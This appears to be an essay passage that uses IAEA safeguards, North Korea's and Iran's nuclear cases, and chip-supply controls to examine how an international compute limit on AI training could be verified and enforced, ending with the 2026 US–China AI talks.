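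Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA Board of Governors can report a state without proof that it has diverted material, if the Board finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. Refusing access therefore doesn't protect a state from being reported. But the Board must also give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, which takes time. A compute agreement would need a similar rule for missing logs and broken sensors, because past computation leaves nothing to measure.

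| Step | Who decides | What can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | Inspectors and the director general | The state refuses access, so the evidence stays incomplete |
| Non-compliance | Board of Governors, by vote | Members doubt the evidence or prefer to negotiate |
| Report to the Security Council | Board of Governors | The Board puts off the vote |
| Sanctions | Security Council, with at least nine of 15 votes | Any of the five permanent members can veto them |
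| Carrying out the sanctions | Individual states | Some states ignore them |

The Board has a lot of discretion. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium without declaring it. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. In its first report, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in 1990 from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon, and the results contradicted the report.

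The ratio of americium to plutonium in the samples showed when the plutonium had been separated. Reprocessing removes the americium, and new americium then builds up at a known rate as one plutonium isotope decays. The IAEA found signs of several separations over about three years, rather than a single one. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same fuel.

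American satellite images showed two undeclared sites where North Korea might have stored more waste. That waste could have shown how much plutonium the country had made. In February 1993, the IAEA asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

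North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors preserve the evidence of how long each had been inside. Later that year, it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two new reactors.

IAEA inspectors verified the freeze at Yongbyon for eight years. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it left the treaty, claiming that only one day of its original notice period remained. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than 13 years after the first finding of non-compliance.

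Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration within months, and they later confirmed that the declared reactor and reprocessing plant stayed shut. But they could not establish how much plutonium the country had already made, or enter a building that the government wanted to keep closed.

The delays would matter even more for a compute limit. The NPT allows a state to leave on three months' notice, which is long enough for a site with 100,000 H100s to complete three training runs of 10^26 FLOP. An agreement could require that monitoring continue or that the largest sites stay switched off during the notice period, but a state that had decided to leave might ignore those requirements too.

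### Iran before the strikes

Iran accepted much closer monitoring in its 2015 deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. The deal limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg and the enrichment level to 3.67%. These limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant daily. They also had instruments that measured the enrichment level continuously and cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

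The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018 anyway, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Iran stopped the deal's additional monitoring in 2021 and removed 27 cameras in June 2022, after the IAEA's Board criticized it. From then on, the IAEA could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran was making.

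Inspectors could still measure Iran's declared uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% just before Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. At 60%, that stockpile would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment, so a state can come close to a weapon with material it has declared. Under a compute agreement, a state could likewise assemble a million registered chips and then break the limit within days.

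On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for a different reason, its failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing began first. Inspectors have never seen the plant, and its exact location is still unconfirmed.

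### Iran after the strikes

The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. A text that the Iranian news site Tabnak published as the agency's report of 13 November 2026 describes what followed. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November, the day the Board demanded a prompt account of its uranium.

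A second war began on 28 February 2026. By June, the agency could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, according to a document quoted in JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026). The Board again told Iran to declare its stocks and admit inspectors. It also asked for design information on Iran's facilities, according to News' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026).

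Later that month the presidents of the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding that mentioned IAEA supervision. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that it gave the agency the task of supervising Iran's nuclear commitments. "In order to supervise, we need to inspect," he told reporters in Tokyo, as Tastan Sevinc (2026) reported. The two governments had set a 60-day timeframe, but Grossi said that carrying everything out would take longer. Within days, the governments disagreed about whether the memorandum let inspectors in. Iranian media denied that any senior official had approved the inspectors' return, according to The Media Line's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections of Nuclear Sites ‘Are Going to Happen’*.

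The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the Board needed this second resolution to send its 2025 finding to the Council. The two votes were almost 15 months apart, long enough for a site with 100,000 H100s to complete about 15 training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

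Russia and China voted against referring Iran to the UN Security Council, where they can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Little had changed by November. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other nuclear facility. The IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. That is not evidence of diversion, and the uranium may still be in the tunnels at Isfahan or under rubble. The IAEA has said it believes more than 200 kg of it remains at one site.

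The two sides also disagree about what has to happen before full inspections resume. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, the United States, Britain, France and Germany insist that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement on its own. Iran, Russia and China argued in a joint statement that full inspections can resume only when the attacks and threats end and Iran has guarantees against new ones.

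Iran's position is self-serving, but enforcing limits by force does have a drawback. The strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants, but they also ended the inspections from which other governments had learned how much uranium Iran had and where it was. Similarly, an attack on a data center would destroy chips that inspectors could count, while copies of the trained model might survive elsewhere.

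### Brundage's reading of Iran

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that an "IAEA for AI" would need access to the largest data centers and credibility as a neutral judge of facts. He thinks the real IAEA largely has comparable access and credibility, and that nobody seriously doubted its main conclusions about Iran. Iran was bombed anyway, so he concludes that such a body may be necessary but would not be sufficient.

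He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can detect large-scale enrichment much more easily than a decision to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had made that decision. In AI, verifiers might keep track of the ten largest data centers but not the top thousand, and they might not notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature.

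A compute limit avoids part of this problem because it forbids an amount of computation regardless of the developer's intent, but it does nothing about the safety feature. Brundage also warns that some dangerous changes in AI could take hours or seconds, which would leave no time for diplomacy. For a large training run, the time is more likely to be weeks, though the largest sites could reach the lowest proposed limits within hours.

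Brundage does not object to the nuclear comparison. He considers chip supply chains easier to monitor than nuclear ones, and thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had survived. The deal's collapse supports his main point, since the United States left even though inspectors had confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

### How heavy the answer has to be

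A simple calculation shows why better detection can't make up for a weak response. Let d be the chance that inspectors detect a violation in time, r the chance that states then respond, G the violator's gain if it gets away with it, and C the cost of the response to the violator. Cheating does not pay if

d × r × C > (1 − d × r) × G.

Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a violation. If states are also 90% likely to respond, the penalty has to be only about a quarter of the violator's gain to deter the violation. If they are 30% likely to respond, it has to be 2.7 times the gain, and if they are 10% likely, about ten times. When the chance of a response is 30%, raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% lowers the required penalty only slightly, to about 2.4 times the gain.

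These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that a response takes the gain away, which is doubtful if the violator has already finished training a model. A government that expects AI to give it lasting dominance may also see G as so large that no plausible sanction would be enough.

### When the violator has a veto

North Korea and Iran were subject to safeguards on all their nuclear material, but the five nuclear-weapon states choose which civil facilities to offer the IAEA for inspection. The United States and Britain first made such offers in 1967, to answer complaints from countries such as West Germany that inspections would put only their industries at a disadvantage. The American offer excludes anything of direct national security significance. Inspections under these agreements are not designed to show that a country has limited its weapons program, and cannot do so.

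A compute limit would have to bind the United States and China first, including at sites their armed forces use. If enforcement followed the IAEA model, findings of a breach would go to the Security Council, where both countries are permanent members and either could veto sanctions against itself. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness, because it gives each of them a veto over its technical body's decisions.

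The 2015 Iran deal was designed so that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognize them, and Iran did not reopen its bombed sites. Automatic sanctions can keep a veto from blocking a response to a breach, but governments still have to carry them out.

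Treaties between two powers mostly rely on the cruder threat that if one side cheats, the other will stop complying. This requires no international vote, but the injured side must be sure of its facts, and there may be no neutral body to settle a dispute. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, whose inspections had ended in 2001. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and after five years of argument the United States withdrew.

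American and Chinese inspectors at each other's data centers could report directly to their own governments, which could respond within days. An international agency would be slower, but other countries would have more reason to believe it, which matters if the response depends on chip makers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A sensible design might use both, with the two powers inspecting each other and the agency checking everyone else and keeping a shared record of the evidence.

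Resuming the race is also a weak punishment for a government that has already gained from cheating. Suppose it trains secretly for 60 days before its rival finds out, and the rival needs another 30 days to restart training. The violator then has a 90-day lead, which is worth little if it soon disappears but is a strong temptation if the violator expects its new model to help it widen the lead.

### Withholding chips from violators

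Making access to chips a reward for compliance is one way to avoid a slow political response. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research, share benefits and monitor compliance. Under a supporting Secure Chips Agreement, states could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. The threat of withholding chips is credible because few companies make them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps in the supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each kind of nuclear-related equipment covered by international export guidelines.

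He would build the system in stages. The agency could grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, starting with tests of frontier models and later adding trial inspections. The chip agreement would start with unique identifiers and a registry, then add random audits and security features on the chips.

Withholding chips would weaken a violator's position over time. If the world's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, a state with 10% of it would have about 4% after a year without imports. But its existing chips would keep working, and 29,000 H100s would still be enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Belfield also assumes that frontier AI will continue to need more computing power. He says that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case for his plan, and both are advancing.

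The threat of cutting off chips also works poorly against the two leading powers. The United States designs most of the chips, and China is trying to replace them. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under license, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of them. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November and that China opposed the restriction. A sanction deters only if the other side would otherwise get the goods, so the United States would have to offer China chips for complying before it could threaten to take them away.

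### A pause built into the hardware

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent most violations instead of punishing them. The button would combine limits built into the hardware, tracking of chips and their users, and legal controls on production and exports. The paper compares prevention to payroll tax, which employers withhold from wages so that the state has less to recover later.

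The hardware measures would include a built-in cap on operations and offline licensing, under which a chip stops working when its license runs out. A third measure, the fixed set, would let a chip communicate at full speed with only a few others. If these measures worked, a violator's chips would stop without a vote by the IAEA Board or the UN Security Council. That would be a large advantage over the nuclear system, in which the plutonium remains usable however the Board votes.

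It is difficult to decide who should issue the licenses. If the United States controlled them, it could shut down China's data centers in any dispute, including one over trade or Taiwan. Requiring both governments to approve every license would let each shut down the other's AI industry. If each government licensed its own chips, neither could stop the other from cheating. The paper does not assume that the political will or the technology is ready. Most chips already in use lack such controls, so governments would have to replace them or monitor them in other ways.

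### The case against the nuclear model

Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argued in 2025 that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong framework for AI. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon. They think the nuclear comparison raises expectations that no AI regime could meet and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

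The argument is strong against any plan to stop AI itself from spreading, because models are easy to copy and a hospital's diagnostic software has little in common with a warhead. The argument is weaker against a high compute limit, which would affect only a few developers with very large numbers of chips. Belfield relies on this concentration when he borrows from the nuclear regime. He would also exempt smaller training runs from the extra scrutiny, so ordinary rules could still govern medical or financial AI.

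Horowitz and Kahn's objection becomes stronger as the limit falls. At the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, which would cover much ordinary research, the comparison with electricity would be fair. Rules for particular sectors would not replace a limit, because they mostly apply when someone uses a model, which is too late if the danger lies in training the model or in its theft.

### The US–China talks

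The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, led by Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round would take place on 27 November. The planned subjects had little to do with a compute limit. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an account linked to Chinese state television, predicted that the two sides would discuss how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries. It also called for consequences for failing to report an incident.

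Presidents Trump and Xi reached their understanding on human control of military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, between the two rounds. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said both leaders want AI regulations. That is hard to reconcile with his opposition to any "globalist regulation" of the technology, unless he meant rules each country would make for itself.

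Some pressure for stronger limits comes from inside the United States. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei, who also wants a slowdown, has conceded that the two countries may not achieve a verifiable limit.

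Specialists in US-China relations are also doubtful. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations now allow. He believes China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up, which gives it little reason to accept a freeze.

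The planned incident channel could still help with a later agreement. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff to the task. A compute limit would need the same arrangements for training runs, along with inspectors to check the reports.
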